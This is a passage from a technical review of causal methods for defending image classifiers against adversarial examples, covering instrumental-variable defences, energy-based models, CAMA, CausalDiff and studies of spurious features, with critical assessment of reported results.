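Ordinary regression divides the covariance of X and Y, which is 4, by the variance of X, which is 2, and gives a slope of 2. The instrument gives the right answer. When R rises from −1 to +1, the average of X rises from −1 to +1, and so does the average of Y, so the slope is

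Cov(R, Y) / Cov(R, X) = 1/1 = 1

If R also affected Y directly, for instance by adding 0.5R to it, the estimate would be 1.5. Researchers could not detect this error from the observed values of R, X and Y, so they usually have to argue for the exclusion condition from outside knowledge.

Removing the confounding makes predictions on clean data worse. Predicting Y as 2X gives an average squared error of 2, while using the true slope and predicting it as X gives 4. In return, a perturbation of 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.1 instead of 0.2. But this advantage depends on the confounder pushing in the same direction as X. If Y = X − 2U, ordinary regression gives a slope of 0, which no attack can exploit, while using the instrument still gives a slope of 1. Removing the confounding would then make the predictor more vulnerable. The confounding account must therefore also assume that confounders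 make networks more sensitive than they would otherwise be.

The timing of the instrument also matters. In the example, R acts before Y is determined. Suppose instead that we record X and Y first and then add independent noise R′ to X. The noise cannot change an existing label, so its covariance with Y is 0 and the estimated effect is 0. If we replace Y with the prediction of the fitted model, 2(X + R′), the estimate is 2, which is the confounded slope. Neither version recovers the true slope of 1. This is a problem for any defence that randomises a photograph that is already labelled.

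### Random masks as the instrument

CiiV, the defence of Tang and colleagues, does exactly that. It imitates the human retina, which has far more receptors at its centre than at its edge:

1. Choose nine points spread evenly over the image.
2. For each point, draw a random mask that keeps pixels near the point and drops more of them further away.
3. Add random exposure values between −0.9 and 0.9 to the image, set negative results to zero, average three such versions and apply the mask.
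4. Train the network on the masked images with cross-entropy and an extra penalty.

The penalty compares the network's features Y_i and Y_j under two masks that leave shares α_i and α_j of the image visible:

‖α_j · Y_i − α_i · Y_j‖

The penalty rests on the assumption that evidence for the real object grows in proportion to the visible area, while a confounder contributes a constant. Suppose the object contributes 5α to a feature, where α is the visible fraction of the image, and the confounder contributes 1. The feature is then 5 when 80% of the image is visible and 3 when 40% is visible, so the penalty is |0.4 × 5 − 0.8 × 3| = 0.4. Without the confounder, the feature would be 4 and 2, and the penalty would be zero.

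The masks meet the independence condition because the computer draws them without regard to the image. The exclusion condition is harder to assess. Tang and colleagues assume it, arguing that real objects change consistently from mask to mask while adversarial patterns are local and collapse. This argument concerns which patterns are trustworthy rather than whether R affects Y only through X. The mask also comes after the label, like the noise R′ above, so it cannot reveal what causes the label. The penalty is better understood as a preference for features that scale with the visible area. A faint texture covering the whole image could scale in the same way and escape the penalty.

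The table shows their results for a ResNet-18, in per cent. AutoAttack used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Mini-ImageNet contains photographs of 100 classes, here scaled to 64 by 64 pixels. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input and combines several predictions.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | mini-ImageNet, clean | mini-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.42 | 0.0 | 71.17 | 0.0 |
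| Randomized smoothing | 83.44 | 40.10 | 52.15 | 6.93 |
| CiiV | 86.89 | 43.23 | 49.18 | 8.73 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.94 | 43.18 | 49.79 | 13.52 |
| CiiV and adversarial training | 81.35 | 54.21 | 42.85 | 19.30 |

CiiV appears to match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without using adversarial examples, and to add 11 points when combined with it. However, randomized smoothing, which involves no causal model, comes within about three points of CiiV on CIFAR-10 and two on mini-ImageNet. Most of the effect also seems to come from the random masks and exposures rather than the penalty. On CIFAR-100, the masks and exposures alone gave 18.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding the penalty raised this to 23.05%.

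I doubt that the attacks were strong enough. When a defence is random, the gradient from a single draw points partly in a random direction, so a proper attack averages the gradient over many draws at every step. Tang and colleagues report no such attack. Their ablation also concerns me, because measured robustness rose as they averaged fewer exposure versions, which makes each pass through the network noisier. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.87% with five versions, 43.23% with three and 57.25% with one. The noisier training might produce a more robust network, but the same pattern would appear if the noise merely disrupted the attack.

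They also ran attacks that don't use the network's gradients, which could in principle show whether CiiV's randomness hides adversarial examples. Under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, CiiV kept 86.75% accuracy at twice the usual budget. But the undefended network kept 68.60% under the same attack, although PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.04%. SPSA was therefore too weak here to rule out that possibility.

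### Noise in the features

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) presents a related method that treats style as the confounder and uses Gaussian noise added to an intermediate layer as the instrument. It builds on the information bottleneck, a training method that limits how much the features retain about the image while keeping what predicts the label. It adds a penalty that requires the output to change by the same amount per unit of noise for every noise sample.

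The noise is independent of style, but it again comes after the label. The penalty also does not distinguish a causal response from a confounded one. In the linear example, the output of the model 2X always changes by 2 per unit of noise, so the penalty is zero.

On MNIST, the method reached 53.71% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 41.84% for a plain information bottleneck and 69.84% for adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 14.06%, compared with 41.87% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy on MNIST was higher than that of adversarial training, at 98.85% compared with 93.92%. Hua and colleagues cite an earlier argument that this type of bottleneck makes gradients unreliable, so the scores under PGD may be too high.

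### A game between an estimator and counterfactuals

*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) uses instrumental variables to study which features of adversarially trained networks still support the right answer under attack. Its version of the method does not require linear relationships.

In the linear example, the error of a model with slope b is Y − bX, and its average product with the instrument is

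E[(Y − bX) · R] = 1 − b

This is zero only at the true slope. For a non-linear model h, the same idea requires E[(Y − h(X)) · g(R)] = 0 for every function g of the instrument. One can turn this into a game in which an opponent searches for the g that exposes the largest violation, and the estimator adjusts h to remove it. Kim and colleagues adapt the game as follows:

1. They split the network after its last convolutional layer and record the features of each image before and after an attack. The difference Z is the instrument.
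2. A small network g turns Z into a worst-case change in the features, which they call a counterfactual. A penalty keeps its average close to the average of the real changes.
3. A second small network h receives the counterfactual and produces a corrected change. Added to the clean features, this should lead the rest of the network to the correct label.
4. Training alternates between the two, with g making the task harder and h learning to cope.

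Kim and colleagues apply h to the real change Z and add the result to the clean features to get what they call causal features. These can't be computed when the network is in use, because that would require both the clean image and its attacked version. They therefore transfer the causal features to a new network in a procedure they call inoculation. For each training image, they look for a perturbation within the budget that gives the same prediction as the causal features. They then train the network with an ordinary adversarial loss plus a KL penalty that draws its predictions on attacked images towards its predictions on the images with these perturbations.

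An attacker computes the perturbation from the image, its label and the network, so the instrument Z depends on the label. If a confounder affects both the image and the label, Z will generally depend on it too, which violates the independence condition. Kim and colleagues defend this condition by pointing out that adversarial training produces robust networks, but a network can be robust even if Z depends on the confounder.

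For the exclusion condition, they feed Z alone into the rest of the network and find an accuracy of 0.0%. They take this to mean that Z is uninformative without the clean features. However, a signal unrelated to the label would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 by chance. A score of zero means the network consistently predicts a wrong class, so Z contains substantial information about the label. The estimator h could use that information to find the correct answer, which would be another form of label leaking. In that case, the high accuracy of the causal features would be poor evidence that they are causal.

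The inoculated network is not random, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test of it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, inoculation raised robust accuracy from 43.0% to 46.2% with Mądry training. With TRADES, robust accuracy rose only from 46.1% to 46.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 80.7%. With three stronger baselines, the gains in robust accuracy were between 0.7 and 1.1 points. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack improved for every network and dataset tested, so the penalty seems to help, though usually not by much.

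Part of the larger gain may reflect a weak baseline. Inoculation raised the robust accuracy of Mądry training on a WRN-34-10 from 45.6% to 49.5%, but Zhang and colleagues reported 49.58% for plain Mądry training with the same architecture and attack.

### The perturbation as a treatment

*Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2023), by the same three researchers, uses double machine learning instead of an instrument. Double machine learning estimates the effect of a treatment when researchers can observe the confounders but do not know the form of their influence. To estimate a drug's effect on blood pressure, for example, researchers train one model to predict each patient's dose from their medical history and another to predict their blood pressure from the same history. They then compare the errors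 of the two models. If a patient received 10 mg more than predicted and had a blood pressure 5 points lower than predicted, this suggests an effect of −0.5 points per mg. Each model must make its predictions for patients it was not trained on.

In the adversarial version, the clean image takes the place of the medical history, the perturbation is the treatment and the network's output is the outcome. Training starts from an adversarially trained network and continues for ten more passes through the data:

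1. Attack every image in a batch with PGD, then split the batch in half.
2. Apply the usual adversarial loss to one half.
3. In the other half, keep only the images that the network now misclassifies.
4. Add their clean cross-entropy and their attacked cross-entropy, multiplying the latter by τ = 1/p − 1, where p is the network's confidence in its wrong answer.

An image that the network misclassifies with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.11, one at 50% has a weight of 1, and one at 25% has a weight of 3. The method therefore gives the most weight to images near the decision boundary, which the network misclassifies with low confidence.

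The connection to causal estimation is loose. Anyone can run the network with and without a perturbation and subtract the outputs, so there is no hidden confounding to remove. Lee and colleagues use the term "causal parameter" for the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, which measure its sensitivity. Double machine learning also requires overlap, meaning that patients with similar histories receive different doses, but PGD picks nearly the same perturbation every time for a given image and network, apart from its random start. The formula divides by the probability of the perturbation given the image, which is unknown, so Lee and colleagues replace it with p, the confidence in the wrong answer.

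The measured gains are nevertheless large. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.5% to 55.6%, and clean accuracy from 83.1% to 84.5%. Combined with synthetic training images on a WRN-28-10, the method raised robust accuracy from 64.0% to 70.5%, about three points below the RobustBench record. These networks are not random either. The ResNet-18 gained 8.9 points under 30-step PGD, so its gain under AutoAttack was almost a third smaller.

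The ablation suggests that the choice of images matters most. When the second half of each batch included failed attacks, robust accuracy was 49.2%, no better than the starting network, so extra training time alone does not explain the gain. Without splitting the batch, robust accuracy was 51.0%. Splitting evidently helps, but double machine learning does not explain why, because both halves update the same network and later passes mix them again.

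Lee and colleagues also measured the causal parameter before and after their training. For the ResNet-18, their training lowered the parameter's average to 67% of its value under ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and to 6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Yet robust accuracy rose by almost the same amount, 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. If reducing this parameter made the network robust, the 94% drop should probably have raised robust accuracy more than the 33% drop did.

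The following table compares what each method adds to Mądry training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent:

| Added method | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiiV (random masks) | 83.94 | 81.35 | 43.18 | 54.21 |
| Inoculation with causal features | 82.0 | 82.6 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
| Adversarial double machine learning | 83.1 | 84.5 | 49.5 | 55.6 |

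The baselines differ by up to 6.5 points, more than either inoculation or double machine learning adds. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate five times that of Kim and colleagues and stopped training early to avoid overfitting, which may explain some of the difference. Lee and colleagues' plain adversarially trained network, at 49.5%, was more robust than Kim and colleagues' inoculated network, at 46.2%.

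## Models that represent inputs as well as labels

Adversarial training, CausalAdv and the instrumental-variable methods all train a network to estimate label probabilities, Q_θ(Y|x), but not the probability of the image itself. Other methods model images and labels together. Some researchers argue for this approach on the grounds that, if the object in a photograph causes the pixels, a model of how pixels arise may remain accurate under changes that mislead a classifier.

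### What a classifier leaves undetermined

A model of images and labels has two parts:

log p_θ(x, y) = log p_θ(y|x) + log p_θ(x)

Ordinary classification trains only the probability of the label given the input. Suppose a two-class network gives one image logits of (2, 0) and another logits of (12, 10). Both images get a probability of 0.88 for the first class, because only the difference between logits matters. If that class is correct, both have a cross-entropy of 0.13. But the log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, is 2.13 for the first image and 12.13 for the second, and cross-entropy training does not constrain it.

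Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use it to represent the input marginal. If f_θ(x)[y] is the logit for label y, they define

p_θ(x, y) = exp(f_θ(x)[y]) / Z  and  p_θ(x) = Σ_y exp(f_θ(x)[y]) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the first expression by the second gives back the usual label probabilities. Under this definition, the second image is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first. The negative logit is the energy E(x,y) and the negative log-sum-exp is the energy E(x), so low energy means high probability.

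Nobody can compute Z, which covers all possible images, but training can do without it. The joint energy-based model (JEM) learns as follows:

1. Start from random noise or from an image that the model generated earlier.
2. Take 20 small steps that raise the log-sum-exp, adding a little noise each time.
3. Update the network to raise the log-sum-exp of real images and lower that of the generated ones, while also reducing the cross-entropy on real images.

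On CIFAR-10, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Most of this gap comes from leaving out batch normalisation, since the standard network reached only 93.6% without it. JEM's generated images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 38.4, compared with about 25 for dedicated image generators of the time. FID compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. Training was unstable and regularly diverged.

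Grathwohl and colleagues found JEM considerably more robust than a standard network, though less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation sizes. Robustness improved further when they first ran up to ten sampling steps on the input, which moved it towards more probable images. In a later test under AutoAttack, apparently without these extra steps, JEM's accuracy was only 4.28%. The learned density also detects unfamiliar inputs poorly. When used to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographed house numbers, it scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard network's highest label probability scored 0.93.

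### Adversarial training as lowering energy

The same definitions give another description of adversarial training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, start from the identity

cross-entropy = E(x,y) − E(x)

For logits of (2, 0), this is −2 + 2.13 = 0.13. An attack looks for a nearby image where E(x,y), the energy of the image with its correct label, is high, and training then lowers the energy there. An attack that raised only E(x,y) cut a standard network's accuracy from 94.39% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the usual attack.

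Zhu and colleagues use this account to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate recognisable images. Starting from noise and repeatedly changing the image so that the classifier favours a chosen label often produces an image resembling that class. They attribute this to an energy surface that is low and flat around real images. To check this, they trained ordinary classifiers on images with random noise. The classifiers could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships when the noise level was 24/255, but not when it was 8/255. Random noise reaches high-energy points less efficiently than an attack does, so it has to be larger.

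During 50 passes through the data, training updates lowered E(x,y) for attacked images, but the changes in E(x) fluctuated around zero. A two-class example suggests why. Suppose an attacked image has logits of (0, 2) and the first class is correct, so the network gives that class a probability of 0.12. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes them to (0.88, 1.12). E(x,y) falls from 0 to −0.88, but E(x) rises from −2.13 to −1.70. If the network had already classified the image correctly, with logits of (2, 0), a step of the same size would have lowered E(x) slightly. Adversarial training therefore makes an attacked image more probable in combination with its correct label, but not necessarily more probable as an image, and in this respect it changes the conditional distribution of labels while largely preserving the marginal distribution of inputs.

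Zhu and colleagues also propose a training method, JEAT, that includes log p_θ(x) in its objective. JEAT improved the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, from 7.50 to 8.80. They report state-of-the-art robustness. However, a later comparison found that JEAT had 28.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, well below ordinary adversarial training, so in this case a better model of the images did not make the classifier more robust.

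### Modelling clean and attacked inputs together

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Your Classifier Can Do More*. They measured how much an attack changes the energy of CIFAR-10 images and found that networks with smaller energy changes were more robust. SADAJEM is a later version of JEM, and EB-JDAT is their own method.

| Training | Average energy gap | Robust accuracy (%) |
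|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 0.06 |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28 |
| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 43.64 |
| Mądry | 1.46 | 55.08 |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10 |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.12 |

The ranking is perfect. However, as with adversarial logit pairing, smaller logits would shrink the gaps without changing any predictions, so a small gap alone cannot explain robustness.

EB-JDAT models clean images, attacked images and labels jointly:

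p_θ(x, x̃, y) = p_θ(x) · p_θ(x̃|x) · p_θ(y|x̃, x)

Each factor contributes a term to the training:

- For p_θ(x), the network learns from real and generated images, as in JEM.
- For p_θ(x̃|x), a five-step attack looks for a perturbation that raises the energy of the image, and training then reduces the energy gap between the attacked and clean versions.
- For p_θ(y|x̃, x), the network minimizes cross-entropy on attacked images.

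In practice, the middle factor's term acts as a penalty on the energy gap, although the factor, read literally, would describe the attacker's behaviour.

On CIFAR-10, EB-JDAT averaged 90.37% clean accuracy and 66.12% under AutoAttack over three runs, with an FID of 27.42. (The paper's introduction mislabels the PGD-20 score, 68.76%, as the AutoAttack score.) The best of nine adversarial training methods with the same architecture, a WRN-28-10, reached 87.74% and 55.52%. On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT scored 68.32% on clean images and 35.57% under AutoAttack. Training used no extra images and took about 67 hours on one graphics card. Adversarial training with a million synthetic images reached 63.35% robust accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that it would take 1,438 hours.

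An ablation on a slightly weaker version shows what the density terms contribute:

| Terms in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of attacked images only | 88.95 | 62.96 | 173.53 |
| Plus energy gap | 89.84 | 64.69 | 42.57 |
| Plus density of clean images | 90.37 | 64.61 | 39.67 |

The two added terms greatly improve the generated images and stabilise training, which collapsed at epoch 41 without them. But they raise robust accuracy by less than two points. Jiang and colleagues describe the first row as standard adversarial training, yet it beats the best adversarial training method in their comparison by more than seven points. Most of EB-JDAT's advantage must therefore come from something all three rows share, and the ablation does not identify it.

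The attack results also leave some doubt. Jiang and colleagues checked for misleading gradients and found that accuracy fell as the budget grew and that iterative attacks did better than one-step attacks. However, FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, had essentially no effect, leaving accuracy at 90.52%. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 39.06%, far below the AutoAttack score. If they had the same budget, AutoAttack must have missed many adversarial examples. The paper does not state their budget, but it was probably larger, because TRADES also fell far below its usual score in the same test, to 22.57%.

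### The causal argument for modelling inputs

Neither JEM nor EB-JDAT depends on a claim about causes. The causal argument starts from the fact that a photograph of a horse has horse-like pixels because a horse stood in front of the camera, so a classifier reasons from effect to cause. According to the principle of Schölkopf and colleagues, changing one causal mechanism leaves the others unchanged, so the mechanism that produces images may stay the same when other conditions change. The conditional P(Y|X) depends on both that mechanism and the frequencies of the causes, so it may change whenever those frequencies do.

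Suppose the label Y is a fair coin flip with values 0 and 1, and the input is X = Y + M, where M is a manipulation that is also 0 or 1. M is 1 in 10% of cases in the training data and in 90% of cases later. An input of 0 always has label 0, and an input of 2 always has label 1. An input of 1 has label 1 with probability 0.9 in training but only 0.1 later. A classifier that learned the distribution of Y given X from the training data therefore drops from 95% accuracy to 55%.

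Somebody who knows that X = Y + M can recover from this without new labels. The value 2 now occurs in 45% of inputs instead of 5%, which implies M is 1 in 90% of cases. Recomputing the probability of Y given X with this new frequency of M restores accuracy to 95%.

The recovery requires M to be independent of the label. An attacker who knows the label could set M = 1 − Y, so that X is always 1 and no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, even though the mechanism X = Y + M is unchanged. Real attackers can make only small changes, which usually cannot erase the label, but they do use the label and the network to choose them. The argument is therefore stronger for accidental changes, such as shifted or rotated images, than for attacks. Like the first step of CausalAdv's argument, it also fails if annotators choose labels by looking at the images.

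### CAMA: a separate variable for manipulations

The authors of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li, turn this argument into a classifier. They relate their model, CAMA, to earlier work on causal and anticausal learning by Schölkopf, Kilbertus and others. Its joint distribution is

p_θ(x, y, z, m) = p(y) · p(z) · p(m) · p_θ(x|y, z, m)

M stands for causes of the image that somebody could manipulate, such as the position of a handwritten digit. Z stands for the remaining causes, such as the writer's style. CAMA is a variational autoencoder, which pairs a network that infers hidden variables from an image with another that generates images from those variables. It works in three stages:

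1. Training on clean images fixes M at 0 and fits the other parts of the model.
2. To classify an image, the model infers M and then estimates, for each possible label, how probable the image would be with that label. Bayes' rule converts these estimates into label probabilities.
3. Given unlabelled manipulated images, fine-tuning updates only the networks that process M. This corresponds to re-estimating the manipulation in the coin example.

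Training on vertically shifted MNIST digits made an ordinary network worse on horizontally shifted ones, but did not have this effect on CAMA. CAMA could learn a shift from fine-tuning on 1% of the shifted test images. It was also more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks than an ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 points.

For natural images, Zhang, Zhang and Li used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. CAMA scored 88.85% on clean images, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. It was more robust under attack, and fine-tuning usually added 5 to 8 points, although PGD with a budget of 0.2 (about 51/255) also defeated the fine-tuned model. They appear to have tested the same adversarial examples before and after fine-tuning, which would have given the attacker no chance to adapt. They acknowledge that their design excludes attacks that depend on the label and the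 network, and so does not cover the gradient-based attacks in these tests.

### The criticism of CAMA

NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) calls CAMA's causal aspect "somewhat decorative" because no arrow runs into M in CAMA's graph. Setting M to 0 therefore has the same consequences as observing that it is 0. Similarly, in the lawn example, switching the sprinkler off and finding it off give the same chance of rain, because the timer ignores the weather. CAMA's training objective is thus ordinary conditioning written in causal notation. The meta-reviewer added that the paper never uses its causal model for a true intervention or a counterfactual. Removing the causal terms would leave a variational autoencoder whose hidden variables are independent.

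A second criticism concerned clean accuracy, which the meta-reviewer put below 50% on CIFAR-10. A model this weak might seem robust only because it has little accuracy to lose. The figure comes from a general remark in the paper about classifiers based on variational autoencoders, made to explain why the experiment used just two classes. Later measurements show that it applies to CAMA too. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, found that CAMA's clean accuracy was below 50% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They restored its clean accuracy by giving it features from a pre-trained classifier, but tested robustness only with FGSM and PGD. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, measured the original CAMA's accuracy as 32.19% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 3.38% under AutoAttack.

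One reviewer considered CAMA a form of conditional variational autoencoder. Zhang, Zhang and Li replied that this describes only the image version of the model, and that they also contributed a definition of valid manipulations, a version for general causal graphs and the fine-tuning method. They added comparisons on MNIST with two similar models, which came close to CAMA on shifted digits or did much worse under PGD. The meta-reviewer still wanted comparisons with other defences, but concluded that the paper's merits outweighed its problems.

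The reply is convincing about fine-tuning and the general version. In an experiment with synthetic measurements, some observed variables caused the label, and others were effects of both the label and other causes. Deliberately giving some variables the wrong role in the graph reduced robustness. A statistician could write the same factorisation without mentioning causes, but would still need a reason to expect one factor to remain stable while another changes. The causal assumption supplies that reason. For adversarial attacks on images, however, CAMA falsely assumes that the manipulation is independent of the label.

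### CausalDiff

CausalDiff uses a much stronger image generator. In its graph, S → Y and S → X ← Z, the factors S cause both the label Y and the image X, while Z affects only the image. For a photograph of a horse, S should contain the shape of the eyes and ears, and Z the colour of the coat and the background. S and Z correspond to content and style in CausalAdv.

The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can create new ones by starting from pure noise. An encoder estimates S and Z from each training image, and the diffusion model uses both estimates when it removes noise. The training loss has four parts:

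- the error in predicting the noise, which makes S and Z describe the image;
- the cross-entropy of a classifier that sees only S;
- an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between S and Z, which pushes them towards independence;
- a penalty that limits how much S and Z retain about the image.

To classify an image, CausalDiff first purifies it, changing it in five steps to make it more probable under the diffusion model. It then adjusts S and Z in ten steps until they explain the purified image well. Finally, the classifier predicts the label from S alone.

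Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare it with several defences on CIFAR-10. StAdv is an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. RDC, a diffusion classifier without a causal graph, combines purification with image generation for each possible label. Results are in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ (8/255) | AutoAttack, ℓ2 (0.5) | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with synthetic images | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
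| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 |
| CausalDiff, purification only | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 | 82.23 |
| CausalDiff, no purification | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 |

A robust accuracy of 83.01% would be more than nine points above the RobustBench record. It comes from a sample of 512 images, so chance could shift it by about three points either way. Classification takes 4.97 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.011 seconds for a large ordinary network.

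The scores may also overstate how robust CausalDiff is. StAdv did not lower the accuracy of the version without purification, though it removed nearly all of the adversarially trained network's accuracy. The attack may have failed to find useful gradients through the ten optimisation steps. CausalDiff also involves randomness, as CiiV does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did pass gradients through the whole procedure, but they describe averaging them over several draws only for BPDA+EOT. That attack left accuracy at 88.48%, so it was weaker than AutoAttack.

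Some of the baselines are also doubtful. The comparison lists CausalAdv-T at 8.76% and CausalAdv-M at 24.36% under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack, but the CausalAdv paper reports 54.09% and 51.56%. Differences in architecture are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

### Does the same criticism apply to CausalDiff?

CausalDiff's clean accuracy is high on CIFAR-10, at 90.23%. On CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy is only 65.62%, compared with 80.47% for RDC, but its robust accuracy is about three points higher than RDC's.

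The complaint that causal language is decorative applies in part to CausalDiff. It never intervenes on S or Z during training or classification, and it could be described without causal language as a diffusion model with two independent hidden variables, one of which predicts the label. But the causal graph does motivate the term that makes S and Z independent. Without purification, this term raised robust accuracy from 65.04% to 69.14%, a gain of 21 images out of 512.

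Other components matter more. When the encoder supplied S directly, without the ten optimisation steps, clean accuracy was 91.99% but robust accuracy was 0.00%. Training had separated the two kinds of factor in the same way, so the separation alone gives no protection. Purification also contributes a lot. An earlier purification method with the same type of diffusion model scored 53.32%, while CausalDiff's purification scored 74.61% with a standard classifier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute this improvement to using only low noise levels, which has nothing to do with causality.

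The best evidence for separating the factors comes from artificial data. The dataset had 2,000 points generated from random vectors s and z, with labels that depended only on s. Under PGD with a large budget, a model that separated the two vectors kept 71.8% accuracy, and one that used a single hidden vector kept 61.4%. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to zero at less than a fifth of that budget. The causal graph for this data was correct by construction, and the part of the data that predicted the label also caused it.

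There is no such guarantee for real photographs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite a proof that models of this kind can identify the true factors under mild conditions, but their loss favours an S that predicts the label, whatever the reason for the association. In Tang and colleagues' shapes, the coloured blocks usually matched the class, so this loss would favour including the colour in S, even though it does not cause the label.

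## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on spurious features?

If adversarial training works by removing dependence on spurious features, adversarially trained networks should rely less on backgrounds and other incidental cues than ordinary networks do. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested this prediction in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* and mostly found the opposite. They say their results challenge the claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features, and they cite *CausalAdv* as one of the works making that claim.

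### A linear model with spurious features

Their theory concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number Y from several features. Core features determine Y, apart from some noise. Spurious features correlate with the core ones but have no effect on Y themselves. If the features follow a normal distribution, a model with weights θ has an expected loss under the worst permitted attack of

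(1 − c²) · σ_θ² + (c · σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where c = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and σ_θ² is the model's mean squared error on clean data. The attack's norm determines how ‖θ‖_q measures the weights. It is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the square root of the summed squares for ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞.

Suppose Y equals a single core feature and the spurious feature is an exact copy of it. A model then makes the same clean predictions whether it puts all its weight on the core feature or splits the weight between the two. The table shows how far an attack can shift the prediction in each case. In the last row, the spurious feature is instead three times as large as the core one, so a weight of ⅓ on it is enough to predict Y.

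| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ε | ε | ε |
| ½ | ½ | 0.50ε | 0.71ε | ε |
| 0 | ⅓ | 0.33ε | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the attacker has to divide a limited total perturbation between the features, so the output of a model that uses both is harder to change. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change both features by the full ε, so splitting the weight between them doesn't improve robustness. Using a spurious feature with a larger scale improves robustness under every norm because the same perturbation changes that feature by a smaller proportion.

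Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically in a model with two core and three spurious features, where the correlation was imperfect. As the budget grew, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it rose only after they scaled the spurious features up. When they then disturbed the correlation between the two groups, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

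In this theory, adversarial training can only increase reliance on spurious features, because the core features already contain all the information about Y and ordinary training puts no weight on the others. Real networks use backgrounds even without adversarial training, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain cases where adversarial training reduces this reliance. The theory also treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, which doesn't fit a cue such as the colour of the object itself.

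### Tests on ImageNet networks

For their main experiments, Moayeri and colleagues took 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks: a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, each trained at five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared these with ordinary networks of the same architectures on five datasets:

- ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The "background gap" is the accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus the accuracy with backgrounds from random classes.
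- Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, but in the test set only half do. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network for this task.
- RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M mark which regions of an image belong to the object or are otherwise essential to its class. Adding noise inside and outside these regions shows which of them a network depends on more.
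- ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

| Test | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap than the ordinary network, ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger gap than the ordinary network, Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Relative sensitivity to the object, RIVAL10 | Lower | Lower |
| Relative sensitivity to core regions, Salient ImageNet-1M | Lower | No consistent fall |

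The effect can be large. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained at the highest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of the accuracy it had with same-class backgrounds, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. Adversarially trained networks also kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did, though this is weaker evidence about backgrounds because ObjectNet also varies rotation and viewpoint. On ImageNet-C, where noise and blur degrade both object and background, the fraction hardly varied between networks.

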